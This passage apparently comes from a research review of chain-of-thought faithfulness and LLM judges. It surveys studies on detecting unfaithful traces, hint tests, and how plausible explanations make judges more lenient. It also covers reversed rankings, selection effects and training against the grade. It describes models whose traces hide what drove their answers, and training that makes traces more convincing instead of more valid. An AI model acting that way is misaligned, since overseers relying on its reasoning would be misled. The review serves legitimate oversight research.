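The logit-based methods need token probabilities, so Shen and colleagues ran them only on the two open models, Llama and Qwen. The better method averaged 47 on LogiQA, 49 on TruthfulQA, 34 on AQuA and 64 on HLE-Bio. The whole-trace judge averaged 71, 73, 71 and 74 on the same traces.

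These scores are less impressive than they look, because about a third of all traces are labelled unfaithful and a method that flagged every trace would have an F1 of about 50. Still, the whole-trace judge beat every counterfactual method in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Gemini's traces on HLE-Bio, where all five counterfactual methods had a higher F1 (44 to 67) than either judge (37 and 43). But a method can get a higher F1 by flagging many traces. On the same traces, two of the five methods had a kappa below zero, meaning they agreed with the experts less than chance would predict, and only removing steps had a higher kappa than the step judge (0.46 against 0.19).

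The benchmark's design also favours the judges. The whole-trace judge's prompt describes the same warning signs that the experts looked for, so a high score shows that the judge assesses traces much as the experts do. The counterfactual methods test faithfulness more directly, because they check whether the trace affects the answer. But they can miss a model's reliance on its trace, because the model may correct an inserted mistake and keep its answer. When the two approaches disagree, the benchmark can't show which is right.

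In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare the text with a partial reconstruction of the model's internal computation and report the best results yet on these datasets. The reconstruction provides evidence that no reader of the text has, but the method is still meant to predict the experts' labels.

### The same traces, three faithfulness rates

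In another common test, the researcher adds a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a classifier checks whether the trace acknowledges this. The share of these traces that do is the model's "faithfulness rate".

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) ran three classifiers on 10,276 traces in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted answer. A program that searched for 38 word patterns counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three LLM judges to review the traces where the program found nothing raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, rated 69.7% as faithful.

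The gap was much larger for some hints. When the hint was an opinion, such as a professor's, the program with the panel counted 97.3% of the traces as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. The program and panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted 2 that they rejected. Kappa was 0.06, which means they agreed barely more often than chance would predict. For hints about how an automatic grader would mark the answer, the two rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points.

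In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then analyses the question and says it also arrives at B. The program counts the mention. Sonnet had to check whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and Young found that it took the analysis as evidence that the model had reached B independently, so it marked the trace unfaithful. The model had given a different answer without the hint, which makes the claim of independence doubtful, although some answers would have changed between runs anyway. Sonnet's label may well be right, but Sonnet seems to have reached it by accepting the model's account.

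The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the program and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. There were no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate. Even with labels, the comparison would have settled only what the traces acknowledge, because all three classifiers read only the text.

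### Does a faithful trace have to mention the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself. They argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They gave three small models hints in the form of a professor's opinion, a note in the question's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the usual test.

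They then applied other tests to those traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the traces in those cases had affected the answer. In another, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it.

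To see whether the models could mention the hint, they sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention it. If *c* of *n* sampled traces do, the chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor hint, this reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at 16 traces. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints.

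This is weaker support than it seems. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time, but someone who reads a single trace will usually find no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random lapses would have produced similar curves for all three hints, but that holds only if each hint is about equally likely to be mentioned. If the chance were 0.2% per trace, at least one of 16 traces would mention the hint only 3% of the time.

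Their causal test is more persuasive. They measured the hint's direct effect by adding it to the question while keeping the trace the model had written without it. They measured its indirect effect by leaving the hint out of the question but inserting the trace the model had written with it. Suppose the hinted answer's probability is 0.10 with neither change, 0.35 with only the hint added, and 0.40 with only the trace replaced. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30. For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though these traces didn't mention the hint. So the traces carried part of the hint's influence and weren't just written to justify a fixed answer.

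Du and colleagues got results that at first seem to conflict with this. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the narrator was not in the wrong, only 15% did. But the hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so it could keep the answer fixed whatever the trace contained. Zaman and Srivastava removed the hint and kept the trace, which shows how the trace can affect the answer without the hint.

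The dispute is partly about what faithfulness should mean. If a trace is faithful whenever it helps cause the answer, many traces that leave out the hint qualify. But a trace that passes on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint still misleads someone who reads it to find out why the model gave its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had trouble with their own LLM judge, which checked whether traces mentioned the hint. It agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint, so always answering "no" would have matched the labels about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

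### Do plausible explanations tend to be faithful?

Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness go together. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared six Gemma 2 models: three sizes, each with and without instruction training. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each explanation on six criteria, such as clarity and completeness.

The faithfulness test uses activation patching. It changes a few words of the question so that the correct answer changes, then copies the model's internal states, one at a time, from the original run into the altered run. The more a copied state restores the original output, the more that output depends on it. Doing this for both the answer and the explanation gives a map of which states matter to each. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same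 pattern.

Across the six models compared, those with more plausible explanations also had higher faithfulness scores on both tasks, one testing whether a sentence follows from another and the other testing common sense. But Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. With six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

General ability may also explain the result, since better models may both write more convincing explanations and score higher on the causal measure. Across the same six models, the published faithfulness scores have a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on the first task and 0.85 on the second. To choose between two traces by the same model, a judge needs different evidence, showing that the more plausible trace is usually the more faithful one. The models in this study also wrote their explanations after answering, so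 the explanations couldn't have helped produce the answers.

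## Why does a plausible explanation raise the grade of a wrong answer?

A judge can expose a wrong answer by solving the problem itself or by finding the false step in the reasoning. If the problem is too hard, or the error concerns a fact the judge doesn't know, it can do neither and has to rely on features that often go with right answers, such as fluent writing, orderly steps and a confident tone. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example. A model asked to name the woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" placed the song on the wrong album, named the wrong person and added details about her link to the band. The story is consistent, so a judge that doesn't know the facts won't find a contradiction in it.

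### More lenient or less discerning?

An explanation could raise the grades of wrong answers by making them harder to tell from right ones, or by making the judge readier to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no decisions, measures the two effects separately. It starts from the share *H* of right answers that the judge accepts (hits) and the share *F* of wrong answers that it accepts (false acceptances):

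*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that every answer makes a more or less favourable impression on the judge, and that the judge accepts an answer if the impression is above a threshold. The impressions of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and *d*′ is the distance between their centres. If *d*′ is 0, the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative value means the judge leans towards accepting.

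Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then *d*′ = 0.84 + 0.52 ≈ 1.37 and *c* ≈ −0.16. With explanations attached, it accepts 88% and 43%, so *d*′ ≈ 1.35 and *c* ≈ −0.50. The judge has become more lenient, while its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has barely changed. If half of the answers are right, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 75% to 72.5%, because the extra right answers it accepts partly offset the extra wrong ones.

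Under the same assumptions, the AUROC equals the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *d*′/√2, which is about 0.83 in both cases. A shift that affects all answers equally therefore doesn't change their ranking. But if only some answers come with a convincing explanation, those move up relative to the others.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this shift with questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tempt models to report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied 84 right and 96 wrong answers. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers kept all of this fixed and changed only the explanation:

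- A plain justification, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote for the answer after the fact.
- The reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with the answer.
- A persuasive rewrite of the trace, using one of 41 techniques that range from compliments to threats.
- An empty explanation, with phrases such as "several key visual elements stand out" but no specifics.
- A trace that belongs to a different question.

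The table shows the averages over the 14 judges, with *c* and *d*′ as changes from the condition without an explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *c* | Change in *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
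| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Trace for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

When answers came with a relevant explanation, the judges' rejection rate fell by about 13 percentage points for wrong answers, but it also fell by about 11 points for right ones. None of the changes in *d*′ differs clearly from zero, although the 95% interval for the plain justification, −0.16 to +0.26, is consistent with a modest change in either direction.

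The judges responded to specific statements that supported the answer. The presence of an explanation can't account for the effect, because the empty explanation made the judges slightly stricter. Rhetoric doesn't seem to matter either. The persuasive rewrites worked no better than a plain justification, and across the 41 techniques the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect.

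Explanations changed even the judges' confident verdicts. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had labelled "definitely incorrect" when they came with a relevant explanation, and 10% when they came with an empty one.

GPT-5.4 mini's true accuracy is 47%, but a developer who estimated it from these verdicts would get about 67% without explanations and 78% with plain justifications.

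The judges were weak at this task. Their average rates without an explanation correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.54, and they got only 52% right when they answered the questions themselves. Cai and colleagues also ran them at their lowest reasoning settings. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 8% to 15% of the scale when the judges used numerical scales or reasoned before their verdict. The increase was 20% to 23% when the answer and the explanation formed one continuous response, as in most traces that judges read.

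With a relevant explanation attached, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges and by about 20 points on average for the eight open-weight judges. The other two proprietary judges rejected more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to between 64% and 68%, but its criterion moved by about the same small amount with the empty explanation, so the content of the explanations made little difference to it. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 28% to between 34% and 39%, and its *d*′ rose by 0.22 to 0.50. However, its *d*′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty explanation, which contained nothing useful, and relevant explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

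### Weak and strong judges

Tu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text, with judges from 2024 and 2025. A judge received either the final answer alone or the answer with the full trace. Without reasoning first, it had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so any doubt counted as a rejection.

In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The researchers report both kinds of error as shares of all 500 answers. The table converts them into shares of the wrong and the right answers and adds the signal detection measures. Each arrow goes from the result for the answer alone to the result for the answer with its trace.

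| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |

The traces made the weak judge much more lenient and the strong judges stricter. Claude's verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0% correct, and the signal detection measures suggest that this was because Claude became stricter. Strictness raises accuracy here because 77% of the answers were wrong, so even a judge that rejected everything would have been right 77% of the time. Tu and colleagues take such gains as a sign that strong judges use the trace to find errors, but none of the four judges became better at telling right answers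 from wrong ones. The small drops in *d*′ could be due to chance, since there were only 116 right answers.

Strong judges did much worse when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces. Claude accepted 12% of its wrong answers without the traces and 63% with them, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 17% to 87%. The traces made the judges more lenient and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude's *d*′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.4 and GPT-4o's from 2.5 to 0.7, so the stable average *d*′ in the image study isn't a general rule. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's wrong traces were especially plausible, but they didn't measure this.

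### Disrupting the trace

Tu and colleagues tested which features of a trace the judges respond to by inserting a few true but irrelevant sentences, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions they made some of these sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted.

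| Judge | Original trace | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | Mostly false sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Irrelevant sentences at the start made every judge accept fewer answers, though they barely affected Llama. False sentences often had a larger effect, but adding more of them didn't always lower acceptance further. GPT-4o accepted only 7.8% of the answers in one of the intermediate versions.

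The acceptance rates show that both judges became stricter, but not whether they became any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek accepted 1% of the answers although 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the right ones. By the same calculation, GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of them.

The inserted sentences make the trace less relevant and coherent. Tu and colleagues describe this as a loss of fluency, but the sentences themselves are fluent. A judge might reasonably take an unexplained remark about the Earth's orbit as a sign that the model had malfunctioned. Still, the judges' task was to decide whether the answer was correct, and the strong judges based their grades on an irrelevant flaw.

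### Does it help if the judge can solve the problem?

Judges do better on problems they can solve. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves. Without an explanation, they rejected 84% of the wrong answers, twice the rate on the main set. Persuasive explanations lowered this to 77%, about half the drop on the main set. Part of the difference between the sets may come from the wrong answers themselves, which GPT-5.4 mini was told to make clearly different from the right ones.

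A judge that can solve a problem can still be misled by a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of the easy questions correctly, but its rejection rate for wrong answers was 6 percentage points lower when they came with persuasive explanations. A judge may not work out the answer itself, even if it could, when it only has to approve someone else's.

Judges can misgrade answers even when they have an answer key and shouldn't need to solve anything. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave 16 small judges the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and asked them whether a student model had reached the right answer. The best judge, Phi-4, was wrong about 10% of the time. The top judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday scenes continue.

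These judges may sometimes have overridden the answer key because another answer seemed more plausible. But misreading which option the student had chosen would produce the same errors, so accuracy alone can't show which happened. The judges in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study tended to follow the key, even when it was wrong.

The wording of the prompt can change how readily a weak judge accepts an answer, even when the judge has the answer key. When Laddha and colleagues told the judges to be lenient, award partial credit and forgive errors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B's changed by only 0.1 points. The researchers think Llama began to accept reasonable attempts that ended in wrong answers. An instruction to be strict also lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy, from 87.6% to 75.7%, when it reasoned before its verdict. The researchers attribute this drop to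 the judge doubting correct answers.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

A right answer may also make a bad argument look better. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, write a correct answer with a wrong explanation and present it as sound. In a separate request, they asked the same model whether the text gave the right answer for incorrect or misleading reasons. In other versions, both the answer and the explanation were wrong, or the answer was right but the explanation was incomplete. They corrected the results for chance with the same formula as kappa, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

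The average score was 0.79 when both the answer and the reasoning were supposed to be wrong, 0.58 for a right answer with wrong reasoning and −0.08 for a right answer with incomplete reasoning. If chance agreement is 50%, as with a yes/no question, these scores mean about 90%, 79% and 46% agreement.

The models therefore seem to recognise bad reasoning less often when the answer is right. But a disagreement may also mean that the model wrote a sound explanation when asked for a flawed one, and then judged it correctly. The researchers used an automated verifier and some manual review to check whether the models had followed the instructions, and found that malformed outputs were rare.

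Even so, a text can follow the instructions closely and still be sound, because the prompt for incomplete reasoning contains a poor example. It asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete explanation is that 11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say this needs further checks, such as divisibility by 5, but it is sufficient because any composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A judge that called this explanation complete would be right but would be marked wrong. The score of −0.08 may therefore reflect flaws in the test as much as flaws in the judges.

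### The halo effect

In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency of a rater's general impression of a person to influence the ratings for separate qualities, so that someone who seems friendly also gets higher marks for competence. A judge could likewise give a reasoning trace high marks for factuality because it is fluent. This would explain why marks for different rubric criteria correlate at more than 0.9 in *Filtered Reasoning Score* and *Brittlebench*.

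Marks for different criteria can also correlate highly without a halo, even if the judge marks each criterion separately. This is especially true of averages over many traces, like those in *Filtered Reasoning Score*. Suppose two marks share a component that reflects the model's general ability, with a variance of 1 across models, and each mark also varies independently from trace to trace, with a variance of 4. For single traces, the two marks correlate at only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging 100 traces per model reduces the independent variance to 4/100 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.96.

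An experiment can settle the matter by changing one property and checking whether the mark for another changes. The inserted sentences about the Earth's orbit come close to such a test. They made the trace less relevant but left the answer unchanged, and the judges became less willing to call the answer correct. This is evidence that the trace affects how judges grade the answer. To test for a halo within a rubric, a researcher could put a wrong number in a clearly written trace and see whether the mark for clarity falls.

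### Is it reasonable to trust a well-written trace?

Someone could defend the judges by pointing out that good writing and right answers often go together. A judge that can't check the answer should use whatever evidence it has. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a polished trace is right = prior odds × (share of right traces that are polished)/(share of wrong traces that are polished)

If 90% of right traces and 60% of wrong ones are polished, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and polish should raise the judge's estimate that a trace is right from 50% to 60%. But if 90% of wrong traces are polished too, polish carries no information. Giving polished traces higher grades is therefore justified only if wrong traces still read worse than right ones, and the justification is weaker for models that write well even when they are wrong.

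*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) partly supports the defence. The researchers showed judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether one, both or neither was correct. The larger judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model's solution was correct, but was often below 20% when only the weaker model's was. The researchers suspect that stronger models have a more convincing style.

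To test this, they trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word frequencies or from sequences of parts of speech, such as noun–verb–noun. The classifiers predicted correctly about 70% to 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges probably said "both correct" often, so always guessing the most common verdict would do fairly well. Some word patterns may also reflect real differences in the reasoning.

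Favouring the stronger model works well for some purposes. Suppose model A solves 80% of problems, model B solves 50%, and their successes are independent. Exactly one model is right on 50% of the problems, and it is A in 80% of those cases, so a judge that always prefers A will pick the correct solution in 80% of them. It will also rank the two models correctly. But it will miss every case in which only B is right, and the answers it selects will be no more accurate than A's.

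The actual judges came close to this. The larger ones picked the better model in every pair, but the answers they selected were on average at most 0.9 points more accurate than that model's own answers.

In the image study, the plain justifications support whatever answer they accompany, so they may hide differences that a judge could otherwise use. The reasoning traces preserve any natural link between good reasoning and right answers, since the model wrote each trace together with its answer. If that link had helped the judges, the traces should have raised *d*′. The increase was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.31, so any benefit was small at best.

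When most answers are right, a judge that trusts the trace can also look more accurate than it is. In Tu and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school math set. When it judged its own answers, it was correct 75.2% of the time without the traces and 94.6% with them, but with the traces it accepted 99% of all answers. To remove the advantage of accepting almost every answer, the researchers took 70 right and 70 wrong answers from a harder set of competition problems. The table shows the number of errors of each kind.

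| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with trace | Right rejected, answer only | Right rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 | 2 | 15 |

Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 87% of the errors without the traces and 92% with them, whereas an unbiased judge would accept wrong answers and reject correct ones about equally often. Li and colleagues' graders of code reasoning also erred towards leniency, and missed errors accounted for two-thirds of their wrong scores.

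Five of the six judges made more errors in total when given the traces, although for DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude the increase was only 2 to 8 verdicts out of 140. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted 12 more right answers and 3 fewer wrong ones with the traces.

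## How can a judge's ranking run opposite to the true one?

When a convincing explanation moves a wrong answer up the ranking, the judge becomes less accurate, but it may still do better than guessing. Its ranking runs opposite to the true one only if it prefers the worse trace more often than the better one. A developer who followed such a judge would get worse traces than one who picked at random.

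Clear examples of reversed rankings seem to be rare. Several studies report correlations below zero or scores below chance, but most of these results are so close to those thresholds, or rest on so few traces, that random variation could have produced them.

### Published negative results

*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) compared judges with human markers on 50 statistics questions. The answers came from five small models: a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the original and fine-tuned versions of a LLaMA and a Mistral model. Doctoral students in statistics helped score the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. The judges used the same rubric and saw a correct solution. When DeepSeek judged the correctness of the original LLaMA model's solutions, Kendall's tau between its marks and the human ones was −0.05.

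The study gives no interval for this figure. If there were no association at all, tau for *n* = 50 would have a standard deviation of

√(2(2*n* + 5)/(9*n*(*n* − 1))) ≈ 0.098

so the data fit a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.14. It is also the only negative value among the 20 for this judge. DeepSeek's other results on the original LLaMA and Mistral models ranged from 0.00 to 0.27, and those on the three better models from 0.14 to 0.40. On the same LLaMA solutions, the fine-tuned Mistral judge had a tau of 0.32 for correctness, so a small model could rank them better than DeepSeek did. The researchers also broke ties by adding tiny random numbers to the scores. This puts tied solutions in random order and pulls tau towards zero.

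One of their examples shows DeepSeek's weakness. A gambler with $50 bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until reaching $200 or losing everything. The probability of reaching $200 is 0.25, but the solution DeepSeek judged used an unsound method and got about 0.05. DeepSeek was given the correct solution and still scored this one 3.5 out of 5 on all three criteria. It gave a flawless solution to another question 4.5. DeepSeek put the two solutions in the right order, but the gap between their scores is far too small.

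Some models also scored below the 50% expected by chance when they judged research proposals instead of reasoning traces. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred, and estimates that other experts would match the preferred choice 77% of the time. Over 92 pairs, the models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. If the pairs were independent, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so 41% is not clearly below chance. The pairs are drawn from 50 proposals, so some of them overlap, which makes the scores less certain than this calculation suggests.

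In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues tried five models with four kinds of prompt, and the lowest of the 20 results was 35%. One random guesser would score that low on 92 independent pairs only about 0.2% of the time, but at least one of 20 guessers would do so about 5% of the time. So even the 35% is only weak evidence that a model did worse than guessing.

The table sets these results beside others from earlier sections. The intervals follow from the sample sizes if the items are independent.

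| Test | Size | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarkar and colleagues: DeepSeek 7B on the correctness of LLaMA's solutions | 50 solutions | τ = −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |
| Mittal and Arike: DeepSeek-V3.1 on completeness, fewest steps deleted | 450 solutions | ρ = −0.006 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Li and colleagues: lowest of 24 results on code reasoning | one of four datasets | AUROC = 0.455 | includes 0.5 |
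| Zhu and Zhang: correct solutions against large off-by-one slips | 36 judgments | 33% right | 19% to 51% |
| Baig and colleagues: lowest main result | 92 pairs | 41% right | 31% to 51% |

Zhu and Zhang's result is the furthest from chance. But they ran the same comparisons several times, so the 36 judgments may include repeats, which would make the true interval wider. The agreement of −0.08 that Mancoridis and Hitzig reported on incomplete explanations is also below chance, though flaws in the test could explain it.

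Most judges that researchers have compared with experts show a clear positive correlation with the experts' grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 such studies, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69. This doesn't rule out occasional reversals. If one study in five had a negative correlation, a sample of 13 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Researchers may also be less likely to publish results for a judge that failed. And many of these judges graded texts such as counselling replies and clinical summaries, which have no chain of reasoning to check.

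### A judge that weighs two traits

A simple model shows when a reversal should occur. Suppose a judge responds to a trace's validity *V* and its plausibility *P*, plus some random noise *e*:

score = *aV* + *bP* + *e*

Both traits are on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation with each other is *r*. The weights *a* and *b* are how much the score rises when one trait increases by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. If the noise has variance *s*² and is unrelated to both traits, the score's correlation with validity is

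(*a* + *br*)/√(*a*² + *b*² + 2*abr* + *s*²)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on *a* + *br*. The term *a* is the credit the judge gives for validity itself, and *br* is the credit that valid traces gain or lose because they tend to be more or less plausible than invalid ones.

Take a judge with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8 and no noise:

| Correlation of validity and plausibility (*r*) | *a* + *br* | Score's correlation with validity |
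|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.28 |

The judge is the same in every row and always gives some credit for validity. Its ranking looks good when plausible traces are usually valid and runs backwards when they are usually invalid. So a developer who tests a judge on one collection of traces can't assume the result holds for another.

With positive weights, the ranking reverses when *r* falls below −*a*/*b*. This can't happen if the judge weighs validity at least as heavily as plausibility, because *r* can't go below −1. A judge could also have a negative *a*. For example, it might treat openly correcting a mistake as a sign of weakness, and score a trace that does so below one that leaves the mistake in.

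The value of *a* can be small even when the judge sees the errors. In two case studies in *RealMath-Eval*, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. The experts required the milestones in the rubric, while the judge was lenient when the solution was heading in a plausible direction or ended correctly.

The second trait can be something other than plausibility. In *TASTE*, the proposals answered questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test hadn't covered. The human raters and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, because every proposal did so well enough. The models often based their choice on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though this is only about three of the 18 such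 pairs.

Measurements of *r* for reasoning traces are scarce, but Raina and colleagues report something close to one in their study of legal reasoning. Across 60 explanations that people had marked, the correlation between how complete an explanation was and whether it predicted the court's ruling correctly was 0.08 (*p* = 0.55). Fuller explanations were therefore about as likely to be right as less complete ones. With *r* near zero, the judge in the table would be weak but wouldn't rank backwards.

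### How selection makes plausible traces the worse ones

When someone has already removed the worst traces, *r* can become negative, meaning that plausible traces are less valid than others, even though good reasoning usually reads well.

Imagine four equally common kinds of trace. A trace scores 0.2 if it is valid and another 0.8 if it is plausible:

| Trace | Score |
|---|---|
| Valid and plausible | 1.0 |
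| Invalid but plausible | 0.8 |
| Valid but implausible | 0.2 |
| Invalid and implausible | 0 |

Across all four kinds of trace, validity and plausibility are unrelated, and the score's correlation with validity is 0.24. Suppose an earlier check removes the traces that are neither valid nor plausible. Among the other three kinds, the correlation *r* between validity and plausibility is exactly −0.5, and the score's correlation with validity is −0.28. Every implausible trace that passes the check is valid, so implausibility becomes a sign of validity. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

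The effect also occurs when the two traits vary continuously. If they follow independent bell curves and the first check keeps the half of the traces with the highest sum *V* + *P*, *r* becomes about −0.47 among those traces, and the judge's correlation with validity falls from 0.24 to about −0.24.

Only some filters reverse a judge's ranking. If style and validity start out unrelated, the filter must give validity more weight, relative to style, than the judge does. This could happen if experts screen the traces first and a judge that goes mostly by style makes the final choice. A filter that discards traces only for looking bad leaves style and validity unrelated, so it causes no reversal. Filtering with the same judge doesn't cause one either. The judge's scores correlate less with validity among the traces it has approved, because those traces differ less, but under the bell-curve assumptions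 the correlation stays positive.

Selection may partly explain the judges' low scores in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each research question, and a grader based on the same model kept the best of every four. An AI agent, with feedback from people, then chose three per question, guided partly by how closely they resembled proposals written by professional researchers. Finally, a judge picked the best of ten polished versions of each. These rounds of grading by a language model probably removed many of the proposals that such a model could easily recognise as weak. The comparison with professional proposals also used information that the judges in the benchmark didn't have. Selection of this kind should lower a judge's accuracy, possibly below 50%, but the study didn't test the judges on unfiltered proposals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

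### Training against the grade

Training can change *r* much more than selection can, because the model learns to produce whatever raises its grade. If it is easier for the model to make a trace more convincing than to make it more valid, the grade will rise mainly because the traces become more convincing. Their validity may then fall while the grade keeps improving.

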